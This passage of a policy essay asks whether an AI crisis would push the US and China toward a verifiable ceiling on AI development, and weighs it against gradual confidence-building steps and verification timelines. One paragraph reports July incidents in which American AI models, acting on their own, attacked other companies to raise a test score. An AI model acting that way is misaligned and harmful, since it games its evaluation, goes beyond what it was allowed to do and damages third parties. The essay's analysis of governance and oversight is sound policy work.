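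Xi's calls for human control of AI haven't required China to give anything up, which fits Friedman's view. But this isn't strong evidence for that view, because nobody has offered Xi a deal that would test whether he means it.

Friedman also argues that fear does not give a government new abilities. A frightened president would still have no trained inspectors, no procedure for settling disputes with Beijing and no legal authority to put Chinese officials in private buildings.

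### Could a crisis speed up the race?

*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that a "warning shot", an accident that alerts the public, helps only if people see AI itself as the threat. If they blame China, terrorists or careless engineers, they may decide that their own side needs better AI sooner. The "valley" is the stage where a government understands that superintelligence could bring decisive power but does not yet see it as a danger to its owner. The essay says this could be worse than the government hardly noticing superintelligence at all.

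In the July incidents, American models acting on their own attacked other companies to improve a test score. China was not involved, yet within two months both Bessent and Johnson were citing it as a reason not to stop. The race argument would probably be even more persuasive after an accident caused by a Chinese model.

The essay is more hopeful about preparing the public beforehand. It suggests that the story people hear in the first days and weeks after an accident matters a great deal, and that their reaction can be far out of proportion to the damage, as it was after some nuclear accidents. Kokotajlo concedes that his own AI Futures Project may have made this harder. He thinks the researcher Richard Ngo may be right that the project reinforces the race with China by writing so much about it. Ngo would rather deny that anyone can win a race to build something nobody controls.

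### Would there be enough time?

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Kokotajlo guesses that companies might reach superintelligence between a few months and a year after they fully automate AI research. Congress took 18 months just to pass the law that let chemical weapons inspectors into private plants.

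A crisis after that point would probably come too late for new verification devices, and possibly too late for a treaty. An earlier crisis would leave more time, but the AI involved would be weaker, and so would the evidence of danger. Plan A avoids much of this problem by setting the deal in 2029 and assuming that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, though Kokotajlo himself thinks that is a rather late date for its arrival.

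Waiting also makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread, that chip production may become less concentrated, and that AI may start to improve itself quickly. By the time leaders were frightened enough to sign a treaty, inspectors might no longer be able to enforce it.

The two governments could gain some time by ordering their own companies to stop training immediately and sending inspectors afterwards. For the first weeks, each would have to rely mostly on spies, satellites and the other's word. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would find this very uncomfortable, but it might accept the risk for a month even if it would never accept it for a decade.

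### Can small steps work without a crisis?

The rival theory is that governments get used to intrusive terms gradually, as the superpowers did when they inspected army exercises first and nuclear missiles later. Even the MIRI agreement allows for a gradual approach. One appendix sets out a staged route that "slowly builds from the current world to the agreement", and another lists steps that people could take immediately.

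Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five small steps:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a promise to publish research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The two governments' announcement at the end of the month roughly covers the red phone and the working group, but not the definition. Even these steps may be partly due to the frightening summer. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the presidents' agenda.

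The Carnegie Endowment favours sharing AI tests and safeguards. China could contribute, because over four years it has built a detailed system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models. These exchanges would introduce to each other the officials who might one day have to negotiate a ceiling on AI development, though they would not verify compliance with one.

IFP would define pacing as an "if-then" commitment. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous, and companies would move people and chips to safer work only if AI crossed a threshold. This might satisfy people who disagree about the future, because sceptics would expect the rule never to apply.

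The same idea could help with a treaty. Suppose Washington would lose 40 units of value under a ceiling and sees a 5 percent chance that AI will cross the threshold. If the ceiling applies only once AI crosses the threshold, Washington's expected loss falls from 40 to 2. But a government may sign such a promise because it never expects to keep it. If AI did cross the threshold, the two sides could easily argue about whether it had, so they would need to agree on the tests and the judges beforehand.

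IFP also wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. But it recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Those controls might lead China to cooperate less on verification, although IFP thinks a longer lead would give the United States more leverage.

Preparation makes sense whether or not a crisis comes, because governments will need tested equipment and trained people if it does, and something modest to agree on if it doesn't. The danger is that they settle for small steps instead of larger ones, as they did with the 1963 test ban, which left out inspectors.

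### What would count against each theory?

If the crisis theory is right, an accident much worse than July's should lead at least one government to offer, within months, something it now refuses, such as letting foreign inspectors count its chips. If a disaster killed people or shut down a power grid and led only to another hotline and stricter domestic licensing, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Supporters of the theory should say now how bad an accident would have to be to change a government's position. Otherwise, they can dismiss any crisis that doesn't as too small.

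The theory of small steps predicts slower, less dramatic progress. The two governments would first define a serious incident, then let their experts question each other about one, and then arrange a visit to a civilian data centre, perhaps by 2028. The theory would look weak if talks went on for years without a visit, or if the next president let the channel lapse, as Trump did with the one in Geneva.

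If Friedman is right, leaders will talk more about the danger while spending more on AI they control themselves. He would have to reconsider if Beijing admitted American inspectors mainly out of fear, without getting chips or algorithms in return.

The next serious accident will provide some evidence on whether a crisis changes what governments accept. The government whose company caused it could use the new channel within days, and could let the other side's experts examine the logs. Neither step would require a treaty, a vote in Congress or new technology.
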